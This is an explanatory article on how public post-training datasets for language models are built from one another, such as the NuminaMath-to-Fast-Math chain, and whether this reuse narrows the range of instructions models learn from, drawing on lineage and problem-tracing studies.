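# How reusing and re-deriving post-training datasets narrows the instructions language models learn from

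## What does it mean to derive one post-training dataset from another?

Post-training turns a pretrained base language model, which can only continue a text, into one that follows instructions and reasons through problems. Developers use several methods to do this. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce given responses to given instructions. Preference training shows the model better and worse responses to the same instruction and makes the better ones more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and is rewarded for good ones. When a program can check the answers, as with many math and coding problems, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

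All of these methods need a stock of instructions. An instruction, or prompt, is the question or task given to the model, and in an SFT dataset each instruction is paired with a response. The two can differ in quality. A difficult geometry problem is worth having even if its solution is poor, since someone can write a better solution later. *OpenDataArena* (2025), which describes a platform for comparing post-training datasets, therefore scores instructions both alone and together with their responses.

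In many public datasets, the responses were written by another model. That model is called the teacher, the model trained on its responses is the student, and the practice is distillation. A prominent example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. DeepSeek used it to write 600,000 reasoning traces (solutions with the working spelled out) and fine-tuned smaller models on them. One of these models, with seven billion parameters, solved 55.5% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American competition for strong school students. DeepSeek kept the traces private, and Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025) recounts that outside groups began making their own. They could use the same teacher because its weights were public, but they also needed questions to ask it.

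### Why builders reuse instructions

Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, used language-model agents to reconstruct the ancestry of public post-training datasets from their documentation. They report that datasets made entirely from scratch have become rare. They attribute this mostly to economics, since reusing existing collections saves builders the cost of starting from nothing and makes it easy to create larger datasets.

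Reuse also helps with quality control. When a question comes with a trusted reference answer, the builder can automatically discard wrong responses, however many the teacher writes. For *Light-R1*, Wen, Cai and colleagues (2025) gathered about a million mathematics questions and kept only those with a reference answer. They could have had several strong models vote on the missing answers, but they left that for future work. A widely used question also has a track record, because other people have trained on it and published the results.

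When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student model on about 3,000 hard questions, selected mostly from public sources, its score on AIME 2025 rose from 54.9% to 65.9%. Anyone who wants a better mathematics model on a small budget therefore has good reason to start from existing questions.

### The operations

Deriving a dataset means making it from an earlier one, which builders do through a handful of operations. Suppose an existing dataset contains the question "A train covers 180 km in 2 hours. What is its average speed?" with a one-line solution. The table shows what each operation does with that item.

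| Operation | What happens to the train problem | Instruction | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-answering | A stronger teacher writes a full worked solution | Stays the same | Changes |
| Rewriting | A model adds a 30-minute stop and asks for the speed while moving | Changes | Changes |
| Generating from seeds | A model reads the problem as an example and writes a different one, about filling a tank | New | New |
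| Fusing | A model joins the problem to one about ticket prices per kilometre, so that solving it takes both | New, from old parts | Changes |
| Filtering | The builder keeps or drops the pair according to some rule, such as difficulty | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Direct inclusion | The builder copies the pair into a larger collection | Stays the same | Stays the same |

Li and colleagues use five categories because they count a filtered subset as direct inclusion. Filtering deserves its own row because it determines which questions the next builder will find. They call re-answering "CoT distillation", where CoT stands for chain of thought, the written-out reasoning before an answer, and they call rewriting "semantic evolution". OpenMathInstruct-2, a large dataset from Nvidia, is an example of generation from seeds. A Llama model with 405 billion parameters produced it using seeds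 from MATH and GSM8K, two older collections of competition and grade-school problems, respectively.

Builders typically combine these steps by merging several sources, filtering them and generating new responses to the questions that remain. None of this produces a new question. Li and colleagues therefore call the instruction a "stable semantic anchor". Responses improve or change style with each new teacher, while the same questions often pass through several rounds of reuse. A dataset can have a new name and entirely new responses but contain only tasks that were already in its predecessor.

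A dataset's data lineage is the record of which datasets it came from. Li and colleagues draw it as a directed graph, with an arrow from each upstream source to the dataset that uses it. A dataset with no known upstream source is a root dataset (their paper also calls it a leaf). The graph includes only the sources that builders chose to disclose, so a root dataset may still have undisclosed ones. Each arrow is labeled with the operation used to derive the dataset, and these labels are less reliable than the arrows themselves. When a dataset is documented only as "based on" another, the tracing software guesses the operation from context or defaults to direct inclusion.

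### Early instruction datasets

Early instruction datasets mostly pooled tasks that people had annotated for other research. Self-Instruct, a method from late 2022, replaced much of that labour by starting from 175 human-written seed tasks and having GPT-3 write thousands more, along with the answers. In March 2023, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) applied a version of the method with a newer OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, as the teacher, and fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on the resulting 52,000 demonstrations. The fine-tuned model behaved much like text-davinci-003 in a preliminary evaluation, and reproducing it cost less than $600.

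Other groups derived new datasets from Alpaca almost immediately. One kept its instructions and had GPT-4 answer them again, which is pure re-answering; the result still circulates as alpaca-gpt4. The WizardLM team introduced Evol-Instruct, in which a model either rewrites an instruction to make it harder, for instance by adding a constraint or a reasoning step, or writes a new instruction inspired by it. They also started with Alpaca's instructions. By the middle of 2023, several well-known datasets with different names, teachers and styles were all derived from the same 175 tasks.

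### From NuminaMath to Fast-Math

Mathematics datasets form longer chains. One links four datasets that appeared within about a year of each other, and each builder documented the work well enough to follow.

The chain begins in 2024 with NuminaMath-CoT, from an open project called Numina. Hugging Face's *How NuminaMath Won the 1st AIMO Progress Prize* says the team collected exam papers and forum posts, from Chinese high-school exercises to international olympiad problems. They ran text recognition on the PDFs, split the text into problems and solutions, translated it into English, and rewrote every solution as a chain of thought with a clearly marked final answer. Numina puts the total at more than 860,000 pairs. Much of the material had existed only as scanned pages or in Chinese, so this was a real addition. But NuminaMath is not a root dataset, because it also draws on existing ones.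 According to *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), it includes MATH, GSM8K and the synthetic Orca-Math problems, plus many synthetic items based on MATH and on some of the competition problems, so it already mixes original problems with their variants.

OpenR1-Math-220k followed in February 2025. Hugging Face took 400,000 problems from NuminaMath 1.5, an updated version with more than 900,000 problems, and had DeepSeek-R1 generate at least two solutions to each. This produced 800,000 reasoning traces in a few days on 512 Nvidia H100 processors. A program compared the final answers with the reference answers and found at least one correct solution for 55% of the problems. Some failures occurred because the reference answer was missing or in a form the program could not read, rather than because of DeepSeek-R1. A second model judged some of the rejects and recovered 28,000. About 220,000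 problems remained.

This step replaced the responses and added no questions, but it changed the mix of questions. It kept only those that DeepSeek-R1 could solve within 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and whose answers a checker could confirm. A question that asks for a proof was unlikely to be kept because it has no short final answer to compare.

Light-R1-SFTData came a month later. Wen and colleagues started from their pool of about a million questions, sorted it by topic and thinned out the crowded categories. They also removed questions that matched items in common benchmarks, to prevent contamination (the presence of test items in training data). Next they had a small model, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, attempt each question, and discarded those it solved too often. DeepSeek-R1 then answered the remaining 76,000 or so, and they kept only the questions it got right. For a second,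 harder stage of training, they chose about 3,000 questions that DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly only some of the time.

The released Light-R1 data has 79,439 items. Wen and colleagues credit 58,224 of them, or 73%, to OpenR1-Math-220k, and only 3,877, about 5%, to their own in-house collection. OpenR1's share is so large partly because the sources overlap and they started with OpenR1. Several of the smaller sources also draw on NuminaMath, as OpenR1 does. Li and colleagues trace OpenThoughts-114k, which supplied 14,214 items, to NuminaMath-CoT. Another 346 items come from s1K-1.1, a set of 1,000 questions selected from a pool of about 59,000, and *s1* (2025) lists 30,660 of that pool as coming from NuminaMath. A single NuminaMath problem could therefore have reached Light-R1 by at least three routes.

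Light-R1-SFTData can cover only about a quarter of the 220,000 problems in OpenR1-Math-220k, since the composition that Wen and colleagues publish lists 58,224 items. The lineage study by Li and colleagues is therefore wrong to call it a "superset" of OpenR1-Math-220k. The study advises builders who already have Light-R1-SFTData to leave out OpenR1-Math-220k, but doing so would lose the remaining problems. An arrow in a lineage graph shows that something passed from one dataset to another, but finding out how much requires checking the data.

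Fast-Math-R1-SFT, the last of the four, is much smaller. Yoshihara, Yamaguchi and Inoue (2025), in *A Practical Two-Stage Recipe for Mathematical LLMs*, assembled it for the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a competition with unpublished test problems. They took three sets of problems from OpenR1: about 3,000 with very long solutions, another 3,000 of medium difficulty, and some 2,500 that DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student model had failed to solve in four attempts. They then added the second-stage questions from Light-R1, removed duplicates, and kept the shortest correct solution to each problem, which left 7,900 items.

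The source sets total roughly 11,500 problems, so the merge removed about a third. Much of that was probably overlap between the sets, although Yoshihara and colleagues give no breakdown, and some problems may have been dropped because they lacked a correct solution. The team wrote no new questions in this step and collected no new responses from a teacher model. Where Light-R1 items had no reference answer, they extracted one from DeepSeek-R1's solution. Their contribution was the selection, and ten passes over the selected data raised a 14-billion-parameter model from 63.3% to 65.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 49.7% on AIME 2025. The reinforcement learning that followed reused the Light-R1 questions.

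### Overlap, narrowing and degradation

Concluding from a chain like this that the field is feeding on itself involves three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

Datasets derived from one another can overlap. Fast-Math draws on OpenR1 both directly and through Light-R1, so someone who downloaded all three would have fewer distinct problems than their sizes suggest. Implicit redundancy is overlap that the datasets' names, sizes and documentation do not reveal. The effective instruction space is the range of distinct tasks a dataset poses, counting copies and close variants as one. Researchers can study both from the files alone, without training a model.

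Another claim is that models trained on such data become narrower, either because they handle fewer kinds of task or because their answers grow alike. This depends largely on coverage, which is how much of what a model will face in use has some counterpart in its training instructions. Heavy overlap between two datasets need not reduce coverage if a builder uses only one of them. To test the claim, researchers have to train models on different data and compare them. Writers use "homogenisation" both for datasets that come to resemble each other and for models whose answers do, which causes some confusion. Li and colleagues write that repeated derivation ends up "narrowing the effective problem space", but their diversity scores describe datasets and don't directly measure trained models.

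The third claim is that repeated rounds make models degrade. In the extreme case, called model collapse, models trained on the output of earlier models, generation after generation, first lose rare content and eventually lose quality. A long dataset lineage does not necessarily involve this process. In the mathematics chain, for example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions in all three later datasets, and none of the builders trained it on the resulting data, so the three rounds of derivation amount to a single generation of teacher and student.

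## Why would repeated derivation narrow the range of instructions?

Between NuminaMath and Fast-Math, the builders mostly replaced or selected solutions and added few questions. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li and colleagues generalize from this pattern. They argue that the quality of a new dataset's responses is limited by the teacher model that writes them, and that the dataset often reuses old instructions, so it has more rows but no new problems. They conclude that repeated derivation creates implicit redundancy, which narrows the range of problems in the data.

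These premises do imply redundancy. If five teachers answer the same 50,000 questions, the combined dataset has 250,000 rows but still only 50,000 questions. Narrowing is harder to derive. The range of questions is as wide as it was at the start and looks small only relative to the number of rows. It shrinks only if some instructions are dropped along the way, and re-answering drops none. Even when instructions are dropped, the older dataset usually stays online, so the loss affects the newest dataset and anyone who builds from it without going back to its sources.

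Li and colleagues assert that the range narrows but do not test it over time, which would require counting the distinct tasks in each successive dataset of one lineage. They instead compared datasets at a single moment, and a new collection they sampled from root datasets scored higher on diversity than eight existing collections. Those eight may have been less diverse from the beginning. Li and colleagues also expect that adding rewritten datasets back into their collection could improve it further, which fits poorly with the idea that derivation mainly narrows the range. In *OpenDataArena*, an earlier paper, some of the same researchers took the density of links in a lineage graph as evidence of homogenisation among datasets, but two linked datasets can still differ widely.

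Li and colleagues cite only one work for the narrowing, *Randomness Is All You Need* by Sandholm, Mukherjee and Huberman (2024), which is about a brainstorming assistant for companies. Sandholm and colleagues collected 313 pairs of business problems and solutions and fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter chat model on nearly all of them, once to propose a solution to a problem and once to infer a problem from a solution. They started from ten problems, such as the difficulty of measuring employee satisfaction, and alternated between generating solutions and generating problems until they had 100 solutions for each starting problem. Variety increased with temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are.

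This experiment involved no training datasets derived from one another. The closest it comes to narrowing is a remark that a few starting problems broke the trend, possibly because the search got stuck in one region of meaning. It does offer some support for a weaker point, that a problem regenerated by a model stays close to the original. On ten held-out pairs, the reconstructed problems had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to the real ones, against 0.23 for problems picked at random. (Cosine similarity compares embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents meaning, and equals 1 for identical texts.)

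The argument for narrowing therefore has to rest on how each operation works. Merging and rewriting mostly repeat existing instructions, while filtering and generating can lose some of them.

### Merging

Suppose three groups start from the same 50,000 prompts. Each keeps a random 80% and has its own teacher model answer them, so each releases 40,000 rows. Merging the three releases gives 120,000 rows. A prompt is missing from the merged dataset only if all three groups dropped it, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. The merged dataset is therefore 2.4 times as large as the original but contains about 49,600 distinct prompts, slightly fewer than the original 50,000.

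The merge recovered nearly all of the 10,000 prompts each group had dropped because the groups had dropped different ones. If all three had applied the same rule and kept the same 40,000 prompts, merging would have recovered none, and the merged dataset would still have 120,000 rows but only 40,000 distinct questions.

Re-answering makes this kind of repetition hard to detect. Li and colleagues measured redundancy by counting rows whose instruction, input and output all match exactly. They found that open-instruct-v1, which gets the Self-Instruct data from more than one source, is 46.48% redundant. In the merged dataset from the example, about 70,400 rows repeat a prompt that appears elsewhere in the dataset, but its measured redundancy would probably be close to zero because three teachers rarely write identical solutions.

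### Filtering

Suppose five builders filter a dataset of 50,000 prompts in sequence, and each keeps 80% of what they receive. The last dataset has 50,000 × 0.8⁵ = 16,384 prompts. About two thirds of the prompts are gone, although each builder removed only a fifth. The calculation assumes that every builder finds another fifth to remove. Builders with similar standards would remove less each time, because prompts that passed one check would tend to pass the next.

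Real filters remove some kinds of question more often than others, so they change a dataset's mix of questions in a way that random cuts would not. The automatic answer checks in the mathematics chain, for instance, favoured questions with short final answers over those asking for proofs. Suppose that 5,000 of the original 50,000 questions ask for proofs and that only half of these survive each cut. After five cuts, about 156 remain, and their share has fallen from 10% to about 1%. In the simulations in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026), biased selection similarly reduced the rarest component of a mixture and in some settings eliminated it. Those simulations also regenerate the data in every round, so their numbers do not apply to a chain of filtered datasets.

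In *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) traced the problems in RLVR datasets back to where people first collected them. They found that later datasets rarely inherited problems from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, even though these were available upstream. Builders may have filtered them out or chosen other sources. Instructions lost in this way can be recovered if someone goes back to the earlier sources. Huang and colleagues used some of the Stack Exchange problems in a new dataset to replace items that had leaked from benchmarks.

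### Rewriting

If a builder rewrites each of 50,000 prompts four times and keeps the originals, the dataset has 250,000 rows. If every variant poses essentially the same task as its original, the dataset still covers 50,000 tasks. If one variant in ten poses a new task, it covers 70,000. The effect of rewriting therefore depends on how much the variants differ from the originals.

Builders often want derived instructions to stay fairly close to the seed instructions they come from. *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets* (2025) describes a project that selected about 1.2 million seeds and had a model make them more specific, deeper or more varied, or add reasoning steps. The project aimed to preserve performance on instructions like the seeds while extending coverage beyond them. A second model judged how similar each variant was to its seed.

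Wording can survive several derivations. OpenMathInstruct-2 was built from the training problems of MATH, OpenThoughts3 took its math questions from OpenMathInstruct-2, and the Dolci fine-tuning mixes include data from OpenThoughts3. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports a search of the Dolci data for 13-token runs that also appear in benchmark test items. Five benchmarks, including MATH, had elevated overlap, with matching runs covering between 7% and 30% of their test text. The paper traces the overlap to shared upstream sources such as MATH.

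Repeatedly rephrasing a text can reduce or increase the diversity of its wording, depending on how the model chooses words. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase a sentence, then rephrase the result, and so on for 50 rounds. When the model always chose the most probable next word, it usually fell into a short cycle. One model alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". With random sampling, the models produced many more distinct sentences. But this is diversity of wording, and a question about the speed of a train remains the same task even if it is worded in fifty ways.

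Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, separated structure from wording more cleanly by studying small programs. They asked a model to change a program, then to change the new version, for 300 steps, and accepted every valid change. To compare structures, they replaced details such as directions and actions with placeholders. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the changes led back to a structure that had already appeared. A conventional mutation method, which replaces a random part of the program with a randomly generated one, did not converge to a comparable degree, so the small programming language cannot fully explain the result. The study did not cover instructions in ordinary language, which can vary far more.

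In all of these cases, rewriting mainly produces more versions of existing instructions. It would lose tasks only if a builder discarded the originals and the variants of different seeds converged.

### Generating

When a model writes new instructions from seed examples, the mix of topics can change even if nobody filters anything. Suppose that 70% of the seeds are algebra questions and 30% are geometry questions, and that the model favours whichever kind is already more common. A simple way to represent this is to raise each share to a power above 1, then rescale so that the shares add up to 100%. With a power of 1.5, 0.7 becomes 0.586 and 0.3 becomes 0.164, which rescales to a split of about 78/22. Using the new questions as seeds for a second round makes the split 87/13, and a third round makes it 95/5.

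Rare kinds disappear much faster. If one kind had 500 of 50,000 questions and a second kind had the rest, the first would have about 51 after one round, two after the second and probably none after the third. The effect compounds only because each round's output is reused as seeds. A builder who returned to the original seeds each time would stay at 78/22. The example also involves no retraining, so it differs from the drift that occurs when models learn from their own output.

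The power rule has a basis in how preference training works. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, took 6,874 pairs of equally correct responses from a preference dataset and found that human raters tended to prefer the more typical one, meaning the one to which a base model gave a higher probability. They then modelled the reward used in training as the true quality of a response plus α times the logarithm of its base-model probability. Training maximises this reward, minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model. Among equally good responses *y* to a prompt *x*, the optimum is

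π\*(*y* | *x*) ∝ π_ref(*y* | *x*)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β,

where π_ref is the base model and π\* the trained one. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, and likely responses gain at the expense of unlikely ones. A request for a new exam question has many equally good responses, so the result should apply to writing instructions.

The power of 1.5 is only an example. It holds when α is half of β, and β varies with the developer's choices. The rule also differs from lowering the temperature. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) explains that the power applies to the probability of the whole text, whereas a low temperature sharpens the choice of each next token separately.

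Some models favour the likelier option far more strongly than this. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to choose option A 70% of the time and option B 30% of the time. It chose A in all 200 calls. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. When they ruled out 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls.

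Jang and colleagues also followed OLMo-2, a model whose developers released its intermediate versions. They measured the total variation distance between the requested and the actual shares, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. The average distance over five tasks rose from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after RLVR. Additional pretraining on other text does not seem to have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 with much more pretraining on code scored 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203, while the instruction-tuned version scored 0.540.

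One exception is the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which came within 0.02 of the 70/30 split and did better on it than its base model. Choosing between two labels is a much more artificial task than writing a question, so these distances are weak evidence about the power that would describe a real dataset.

### Repetition across batches

If a model favours likely instructions, a builder who asks it for many new ones should get repeats within a single round. Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, measured this repetition as the baseline for a method of preventing it. They asked gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, for five items in each of 200 calls. Each call began with an empty context, so the model had no access to its earlier output. They then counted how many of the 250 items in the last 50 batches were near-duplicates of items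 in the first 50 batches, with a cosine similarity above 0.85.

| What the model wrote | Late items that duplicate early ones (one run each) |
|---|---|
| Exam questions in introductory biology and computer science | 34% |
| Creative writing prompts | 8.4% |
| Ideas for sustainable packaging | 4% |

The differences between domains are large, but the exact figures vary with the run and the embedding model. Over three runs, the packaging rate averaged 5.6%, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points. When Lingo and Chhajer measured packaging ideas with a different embedding model, the rate at the same threshold was only 0.8%. They did not repeat this check for the exam questions, which had the most striking result. The choice of generator also matters. In a version of the packaging experiment that filtered out obvious and duplicate ideas, they rejected 30.1% of the ideas from Claude Haiku 4.5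 and 5.7% of those from gpt-5-mini.

The model does not change between calls, so the last batch comes from the same distribution as the first, although Lingo and Chhajer describe the effect as a progressive loss of diversity. Repeats accumulate as they would if someone drew exam questions from an urn and put each one back. If all the questions were equally likely, a rate of 34% would mean that the urn held about 600 of them. But some questions are much more likely than others, so a builder would keep seeing the common ones while rare ones took a very long time to appear. Removing duplicates afterwards gives an accurate count but does not add the questions that never came up.

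Varying the prompt helps only partly. In *Self-Study Reconsidered*, Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026) had two Qwen3 models write questions and other requests about documents, using five types of prompt, and identified the passages that each request drew on. The share of the text used rose quickly and then levelled off. On the two larger document collections, 65,000 requests per collection still left between 14% and 25% of the text unused. Even within one type of prompt, the models tended to use a passage many times or not at all.

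Different types of prompt also drew on many of the same passages. On these collections, an average pair of prompt types shared 39% to 46% of the passages that either one used. Some of this overlap would be expected by chance, since two random selections that each cover 60% of a text would overlap by about 43%. A further test gives clearer evidence that the models favour some passages over others. When Alimaskina and colleagues placed a banner above an unremarkable paragraph to mark it as important, the share of questions that drew on it rose from 25.2% to 36.3%, although the paragraph was unchanged.

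### When derivation widens the range

A derived dataset can also take in new material, so none of these mechanisms makes narrowing inevitable. The most direct way is to add new seeds, as Numina did when it digitised and translated exam papers. A model can also write instructions from outside text, as in SynthQuestions, a synthetic dataset grounded in web documents and presented in *From Real to Synthetic* (2025). On a two-dimensional map of 10,000 instructions from each of several synthetic datasets, SynthQuestions covered the largest area. Such maps distort distances, so the area is only weak evidence of breadth.

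*Increasing LLM Coding Capabilities through Diverse Synthetic Coding Tasks* (2025) describes a fusion pipeline in which a model reads five seed tasks and writes a new one that combines elements of at least two. With 50,000 seeds there are about 1.25 billion possible pairs, so the combinations are practically unlimited. However, the new tasks may still require only skills already in the seeds, and a model that favours certain combinations will repeat them. The pipeline also mixes the original seeds back in after every 200,000 accepted tasks, which should slow the compounding described in the algebra and geometry example.

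Making tasks harder can extend the range in another direction. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind the lineage study) did this for tasks that an AI agent completes by typing commands into a computer. In each round, a model lengthened the reference solution of an existing task and adjusted the instruction and the automatic checker to match. The team ran every new task in a fresh environment before accepting it. In fifteen rounds, 639 seed tasks grew into 37,484. The median solution grew from 67 lines to 374, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's success rate by the strictest criterion fell from 72% on the seeds to 4% on the last round.

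The team also capped the number of descendants from any one task, and set similar caps on categories and types of rewrite. The mix of subject domains hardly changed. The effective number of domains, which weights common domains more heavily than rare ones, was 11.22 for the seeds and 11.09 after fifteen rounds. But the two smallest domains, machine learning and virtualization, started with only a few seeds between them, and both had vanished by the last round. Each task counted towards the domain of its original seed, however much it had changed. The stable mix therefore indicates that the large domains kept their shares, but tasks from different domains could still have grown more alike.

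## How much do public datasets share the same sources?

Public datasets of mathematics problems draw heavily on the same few sources. In the most detailed study so far, five sources account for about 70% of 1.45 million distinct problems. The evidence is weaker for code, science and general conversation, where researchers have mostly traced datasets by reading their documentation rather than comparing their contents.

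Most of the figures come from three studies. Researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published *OpenDataArena* in December 2025 and the lineage study by Li and colleagues in April 2026. Huang and colleagues, at Peking University and Tencent, published the third study, which traces individual problems in RLVR datasets, in May 2026.

### Tracing datasets through their documentation

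Li and colleagues started with 83 popular text datasets on Hugging Face, the website that hosts most public datasets. For each one, a language-model agent read the dataset's description and looked for links to papers, code and blog posts, which other agents fetched and summarised. Tracing agents then listed the datasets it was built from, recording for each source the type of derivation, a confidence score and the passage that supports the link. They were instructed to ignore datasets mentioned only as benchmarks or for comparison. A last agent converted informal names into standard identifiers so that a dataset with two names would not appear twice in the graph.

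The software discards an arrow if the supposed source is newer than the dataset built from it, and people review arrows with low confidence scores. The procedure then repeats for every source it found, stopping at datasets that have no documented source or that appeared before 2020.

Starting from 83 datasets produced a graph of 430 datasets and 971 arrows. In *OpenDataArena*, the Shanghai researchers applied an earlier version of the method to 70 datasets that ranked highly on their own leaderboard, and got 411 datasets and 941 arrows. These results are not independent, because the teams overlap and the method is nearly the same. The two graphs are probably much the same too, since starting from 13 more datasets added only 19 to the total.

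*OpenDataArena* also gives a separate graph for each subject. Tracing the ancestors of 30 mathematics datasets produced a graph of 378 datasets, compared with 371 for 30 code datasets, 352 for 25 general datasets, and 331 for only 10 science datasets. The ancestors of those 10 science datasets therefore make up four fifths of the combined graph.

That sounds like very dense sharing, but one large collection could produce it. AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, which mixes mathematics, code, science and general questions, has 19 direct sources and supposedly 435 sources in total. Any subject graph that includes it will also include almost everything upstream. (The figure of 435 cannot be right as a count of distinct datasets, since the combined graph has only 411.)

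Four large collections also receive about a third of the arrows (314 of 971) in the graph by Li and colleagues: FineWeb, xP3, the Aya collection and P3. FineWeb, which is a corpus of web pages for pretraining and not a set of instructions, receives 111 of them. Much of the graph therefore shows what went into a few very broad collections rather than how post-training datasets copy one another.

The most reused sources are in mathematics, where 19 datasets draw directly on MATH, 14 on GSM8K and 13 on NuminaMath-CoT. In code, 11 datasets draw on TACO, 10 on APPS and 9 on CodeContests, all of which consist largely of competition programming problems. Among general datasets, FLAN is the most reused, with only 7 datasets drawing on it, followed by Alpaca with 6.

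Direct reuse is therefore heaviest in mathematics and code, where problems with checkable answers are valuable and hard to write. But these counts are of datasets, not rows. All 12,500 problems in MATH would make up only about 1% of a million-row dataset.

### Depth and dates

The two Shanghai studies report different chain lengths. Depth presumably means the number of steps from a dataset back to its most distant root, although neither study defines how it averages this. The last column of the table is calculated from the two columns before it and gives the average depth of non-root datasets, assuming that roots count as depth zero.

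| Domain | Average depth in OpenDataArena | Average depth in Li and colleagues | Root datasets in Li and colleagues | Implied depth without roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5.18 | 2.92 | 38% | 4.7 |
| Code | 4.15 | 2.12 | 44% | 3.8 |
| General | 4.83 | 1.05 | 68% | 3.3 |
| Science | 3.71 | 2.82 | 48% | 5.4 |

Li and colleagues attribute the gap between 2.92 and 1.05 to builders of mathematics datasets repeatedly refining the same material, while builders of general datasets gather material from many places. The gap is much smaller in *OpenDataArena*, where the averages are 5.18 and 4.83.

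The two studies' averages probably differ because they cover different sets of datasets. Two thirds of the general datasets in the later graph are roots, many probably included only because a collection like P3 lists them as components. Leaving out roots raises the general average to 3.3, compared with 4.7 for mathematics. Mathematics chains may well be longer than general ones, but probably not by a factor of nearly three. For science, however, leaving out roots increases the disagreement between the studies.

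Li and colleagues' figure for the longest chain is also inconsistent with the rest of their paper. They list OmniThought as their deepest dataset, at nine steps, but elsewhere they trace OmniThought-0528 to OmniThought. That should put OmniThought-0528 at ten steps or more, yet it is missing from the list. *OpenDataArena* gives OmniThought-0528 a depth of 11.

Li and colleagues also report that the number of new general root datasets fell from 41 in 2024 to 5 in 2025, and conclude that the supply of new general material has levelled off. But their method would produce a drop like this even if the supply had stayed constant. It works backwards from datasets that are already popular, so a new root dataset appears in the graph only if it is popular itself or if someone has used it to build a popular dataset. By December 2025, the date on the team's graph, root datasets from that year had had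 little time to meet either condition. A popular derived dataset doesn't face the delay of waiting for others to build on it, because it can be one of the 83 datasets the method starts from. This difference may also explain part of the rise in derived mathematics datasets, from 18 in 2024 to 33 in 2025.

### Tracing the problems themselves

Huang and colleagues compared the text of the problems, so their method, ATLAS, can detect copying that no builder disclosed. They assembled 13 RLVR training datasets and five upstream collections, all mathematical. They manually inspected 30 to 50 items from each dataset and put the questions into a common format, because builders often attach different instructions to the same question.

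The researchers computed a SHA-1 hash for each question, a 40-character code that is identical for identical text. They went through the datasets in order of release and recorded where each question first appeared and where it reappeared. Changing a single character changes the hash completely, so this step misses reworded or reformatted questions. For the unmatched questions, they used embeddings to search for similar ones and judged the candidates by hand. If more than 1% remained without a source, they looked for collections they might have missed, added them and started again.

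The final index has 1,450,827 entries, one for each distinct question. The 18 datasets total about 3.7 million rows, so each question appears about 2.5 times on average. Some of this repetition is expected because NuminaMath-CoT and its updated version, NuminaMath 1.5, overlap and together account for nearly half of the rows.

Huang and colleagues report that over 99.7% of the questions come from 20 "atomic" sources, the places where someone originally collected or constructed them. But in their detailed breakdown, the 20 sources contain 1,440,660 questions, or 99.3%. The 99.7% figure also includes 6,093 questions from benchmarks, which their creators published as tests. Another 4,074 questions have no known source.

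The five largest sources are as follows.

| Source | Distinct questions | Share of the index |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese school exercises | 342,217 | 23.6% |
| Olympiad problems | 296,998 | 20.5% |
| Synthetic problems modelled on MATH | 149,520 | 10.3% |
| Orca-Math (synthetic) | 125,311 | 8.6% |
| Posts from the Art of Problem Solving forum | 107,244 | 7.4% |

The total of 99.3% is less impressive than it looks because the search continued until less than 1% remained unexplained. Any completed search would have produced a figure above 99%. The index also includes the upstream collections, so a NuminaMath problem counts as traced even if no later builder used it, and NuminaMath already labels its problems by source.

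The five largest sources are all components of NuminaMath. Huang and colleagues conclude that most RLVR datasets are variants of a small set of shared sources and that few add new data. Their comparison of datasets supports this, although the proportions of the sources vary considerably between datasets. Some of the reused data has also been reworked. Eurus-2-RL-Data contains NuminaMath multiple-choice questions converted into open-ended ones, and many later datasets inherited the converted versions.

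The number 20 depends on how finely one divides the sources. Huang and colleagues merged 35 narrower labels to reach it, and the olympiad label alone covers hundreds of thousands of problems from many competitions, so a small number of sources can still cover a wide range of problems. Some of the 20 are not independent, since MATH and the synthetic problems modelled on it count as two sources. Four others (Big-Math, STILL, AReaL-boba and DAPO) are named after training datasets. The roughly 70,000 questions under those labels, about 5% of the index, can be traced only as far as another builder's collection.

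The two kinds of tracing can describe the same dataset very differently. In the graph by Li and colleagues, DeepMath-103K has a depth of eight, which makes it one of the five most derived datasets. Yet nearly all of the 97,025 Stack Exchange problems in ATLAS seem to have entered the RLVR datasets through DeepMath-103K, which has only about 103,000 problems in total. Although its builders obtained them through a long chain of intermediate collections, most of the problems were new to people who train models with RLVR. A deep lineage is therefore poor evidence that a dataset contains nothing new.

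### Exact duplicates

Li and colleagues checked the 83 starting datasets for exact duplicates by comparing whole rows. In 17 of them, more than 1% of the data was duplicated. The other 66, or about 80%, had almost no duplicates.

The highest rate was 46.48%, for open-instruct-v1. Three coding datasets came next: opc-sft-stage2 at 27.96%, codeforces-cots at 23.12% and Python-Code-23k-ShareGPT at 19.89%. The rate fell to 8% for the fifth dataset and about 4% for the tenth.

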